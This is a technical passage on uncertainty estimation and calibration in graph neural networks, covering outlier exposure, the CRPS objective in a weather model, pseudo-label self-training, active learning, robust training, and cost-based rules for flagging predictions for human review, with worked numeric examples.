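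where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the energy of a familiar node and $E_{\text{out}}$ that of an example outlier. With limits of −5 and −1, a familiar node with an energy of −3 adds 4 to the bracket, and an outlier with an energy of −4 adds 9. Training lowers the first energy and raises the second until both reach their limits. GNNSafe has a version that uses such a penalty.

The outliers used in training determine which outliers the network learns to recognise. A diabetes network trained with kidney papers as outliers may recognise other kidney papers but still give low energy to papers on heart disease. Outliers made from random noise are easy to produce, but a network trained with them may learn to recognise only noise.

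Kong, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Two Birds with One Stone*, do not need examples when classifying whole graphs. Their network learns a few typical patterns for each class and compares each new graph with them. If a graph resembles none, the part of its representation based on this comparison becomes a standard normal distribution, which carries no information about the class. The classifier also receives the graph's own representation, so it can still make a confident prediction. They report an ECE up to 4.8% lower than the best earlier method's, with similar accuracy.

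### A score that rewards spread in weather forecasts

Google DeepMind's weather model FGN uses a training objective that shapes uncertainty directly. Graph network layers transfer the weather data from a grid to a mesh around the globe and back, and a graph transformer updates the mesh in between. The training objective is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). For a forecast distribution $F$ and an observed value $y$,

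$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $F$, and lower is better. The first term penalises distance from the observation. The second rewards spread between the draws.

Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 10 or 14 degrees, with equal probability. A single forecast of 12 degrees will be off by 2, so it scores 2. A forecast that gives each temperature half the probability is also off by 2 on average, but two independent draws from it differ by 2 on average, half of which is subtracted, so it scores 1. If the temperature were certain to be 12, the single forecast would score 0 and the split forecast 1. Spreading the forecast therefore improves (lowers) the score only when the spread matches real uncertainty.

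In the deep ensembles of GNNs described earlier, each member trains on its own loss, so there is no such reward, and the members' predictions barely differ. FGN also trains several networks, but each one receives random noise that changes its forecast, and training on the CRPS adjusts how much those forecasts differ. Google DeepMind reports that FGN beat its earlier model, GenCast, on 99.9% of the combinations of weather variable and forecast time. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the two models also generate their random forecasts differently.

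### Giving doubtful nodes less weight, or more

A network that predicts numbers can learn how much to trust each training label. If it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each node, the negative log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2$$

For a node with an error of 2, this loss is 2.00 if the variance is 1 and 1.19 if the variance is 4. The larger variance also divides the gradient for the mean by 4, so noisy nodes have less influence. But the network can give a node a large variance only because it has not yet learned to predict that node, and the smaller gradient then slows learning.

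In other cases, uncertain nodes should get more weight. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a method for networks that add their own confident predictions to the training set. The most confident nodes tend to be easy, so adding them makes the training data less like the rest of the graph. To counter this, the method weights nodes by *information gain*, which the entropy difference measures.

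Both rules can be right, because a model learns little from an uncertain node's label if the uncertainty is aleatoric and a lot if it is epistemic. In practice, the scores for the two kinds of uncertainty are often correlated, which makes it hard to know which rule to apply.

### How self-training reinforces mistakes

Self-training can use only the network's confident predictions as pseudo-labels, but if the network is over-confident, more of these labels are wrong than its confidence implies. Suppose a network trains on PubMed with the usual 60 labels and accepts 300 pseudo-labels with an average confidence of 0.95. If the network is calibrated, about 15 of the pseudo-labels are wrong. If it is over-confident and only 80% are right, 60 are wrong, which equals the number of genuine labels.

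Training then increases the network's confidence in these mistakes. In the example of the four diabetes papers with the wrong feature for D, the network assigns every paper to type 1. A threshold of 0.90 accepts the pseudo-labels for A, C and D, two of which are wrong, and rejects the correct one for B. The table shows the probability of type 1 before and after one gradient step on the three accepted pseudo-labels, with a learning rate of 1 for the overall scale of the weights.

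| Paper | True type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| B | 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| C | 2 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| D | 2 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

All three gradients raise the probability of the predicted class, because each pseudo-label is the class the network already predicted. Further steps would raise these probabilities again without any new evidence about the papers. The predictions match the pseudo-labels 100% of the time throughout, so only genuine labels can show whether the added confidence is justified.

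Calibration helps set a sensible threshold. Wang and colleagues use CaGCN's confidence to decide which pseudo-labels to accept, and *GCL* also applies its loss to self-training. Calibration cannot solve the problem with the four papers, because C's prediction is wrong but has the highest confidence, and it would still rank first with a single temperature. A model calibrated before the first round may not stay calibrated after it, so anyone who trains for several rounds should recalibrate after each one, using held-out labels that are never used for training.

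### Choosing which nodes to label

*Active learning* selects the nodes for a person to label whose labels would help most. A common rule is to choose the nodes whose predictions have the highest entropy. Wang and colleagues report that methods using uncertainty alone rarely beat those that combine it with other measures.

Entropy does not separate epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty, so some methods train a committee of networks and select the nodes on which their predictions differ. The most uncertain nodes may also be unusual ones, whose labels provide little information about the rest of the graph. According to Wang and colleagues, the first framework for active learning on graphs combined entropy with a node's centrality and the number of similar nodes around it.

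The selected nodes can also be redundant. If ten linked papers are all uncertain for the same reason, labeling one may settle most of the others. A later method accounts for this by choosing the set of nodes whose labels would most reduce uncertainty across the graph, assuming that labels spread to nearby and similar nodes.

Nodes that were labelled because the network was unsure about them are unsuitable for calibration. Their conformal scores will tend to be higher than those of ordinary nodes, which makes the threshold too high and the prediction sets too large. A temperature fitted on them may also be wrong. Part of the labelling budget should go to a random sample of nodes for calibration.

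### Whether robust training also improves calibration

Few experiments measure both robustness and calibration. Chen and colleagues note that researchers usually judge distributionally robust and adversarial training by performance on changed graphs, which does not show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Invariant risk minimisation is partly a calibration objective, because its penalty is zero only if the best temperature is 1 in every environment. This gives some theoretical reason to expect a benefit. But the penalty measures calibration on training data. In a two-class task, a network that predicts all its training labels correctly with a confidence of 0.99 has a penalty of only 0.002, however over-confident it is on new nodes.

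Adversarial training could make under-confidence worse. In the four-paper example, adding the edge A–D makes the GCN misclassify paper A. If training minimises the worst-case loss on A and can change only the overall scale of the weights, it shrinks them to zero, because any larger scale makes the attacked prediction more confidently wrong. The network's confidence on A in the clean graph then falls from 0.93 to 0.50. The effect may be smaller in a real network, which can also learn to rely less on suspicious edges, but it is still a reason to check calibration after adversarial training.

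Huang and colleagues tested calibration methods under shift by keeping the labels of Cora and CiteSeer and randomly rewiring the edges. The table gives the ECE in percent.

| Training | Cora, original | Cora, rewired | CiteSeer, original | CiteSeer, rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.5 | 7.2 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| AU-LS | 4.3 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| SCAR | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

The ordinary network's ECE fell under the shift because its accuracy dropped closer to its low confidence. A robust method that preserved accuracy while confidence stayed low could have a higher ECE than a network making more mistakes. Any study of this question therefore has to report accuracy alongside the ECE. G-ΔUQ, which trains with random anchors, is one of the few methods with favourable results on both, since it raised accuracy slightly and lowered the ECE on the shifted versions of Cora.

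### Fewer errors or flagged errors

Suppose two networks each classify 1,000 nodes. Network A gets 850 right. Network B gets 820 right, but it flags 200 of its predictions as doubtful, and 120 of those are wrong. If a person takes over the flagged nodes, 60 errors remain among the other 800, an error rate of 7.5% compared with 15% for A.

Whether B is preferable depends on how the burden of a check compares with the harm of an undetected error. Suppose an undetected error carries a penalty of 1, a check carries a penalty of $r$, and the person checking is always right. A's total penalty is 150 and B's is $60 + 200r$, so B's is lower if $r$ is below 0.45. If the person gets 10% of the flagged nodes wrong, 20 more errors remain and the limit falls to 0.35. B is the better choice in a clinic, where a missed case may be far worse than a second look, but A may be better for sorting papers by subject.

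This comparison is unfair because A could also flag its 200 least confident predictions. If these contained 90 of its 150 errors, 60 errors would remain among the other 800 nodes, as with B. A would need to catch only 60% of its errors to match B, which catches 67%. If A's confidence were useless, flagging 200 nodes would be no better than choosing them at random. They would contain about 30 errors, and the error rate on the rest would still be 15%. A more accurate model can therefore reach the same error rate with worse uncertainty estimates, but it still needs them to be informative.

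B's flags are also unusually informative, because 60% of the flagged predictions are wrong. With two classes, reversing all of them would get 860 nodes right, more than A gets, without any checking. Calibrated confidence could not produce such flags in a two-class task, because the predicted class would always have a probability of at least 0.5. The example therefore requires either more classes or a separate source of information about errors.

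If confidence is calibrated, the best rule is to flag a node when the probability that its prediction is wrong exceeds the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error. If a check costs a fifth as much as an error, this rule flags every prediction with confidence below 0.80.

A model cannot always abstain. A weather model has to forecast every location, and a payment system may have to approve or block a transfer before anyone can review it. If the system approves the transfers it is unsure about, it in effect predicts that they are honest. Review capacity may also be too small. If a shift or an attack raises the number of flags from 200 to 600 and staff can still review only 200, the other 400 need a default decision. In these cases only a lower error rate helps, although uncertainty estimates can still determine which nodes staff review first.
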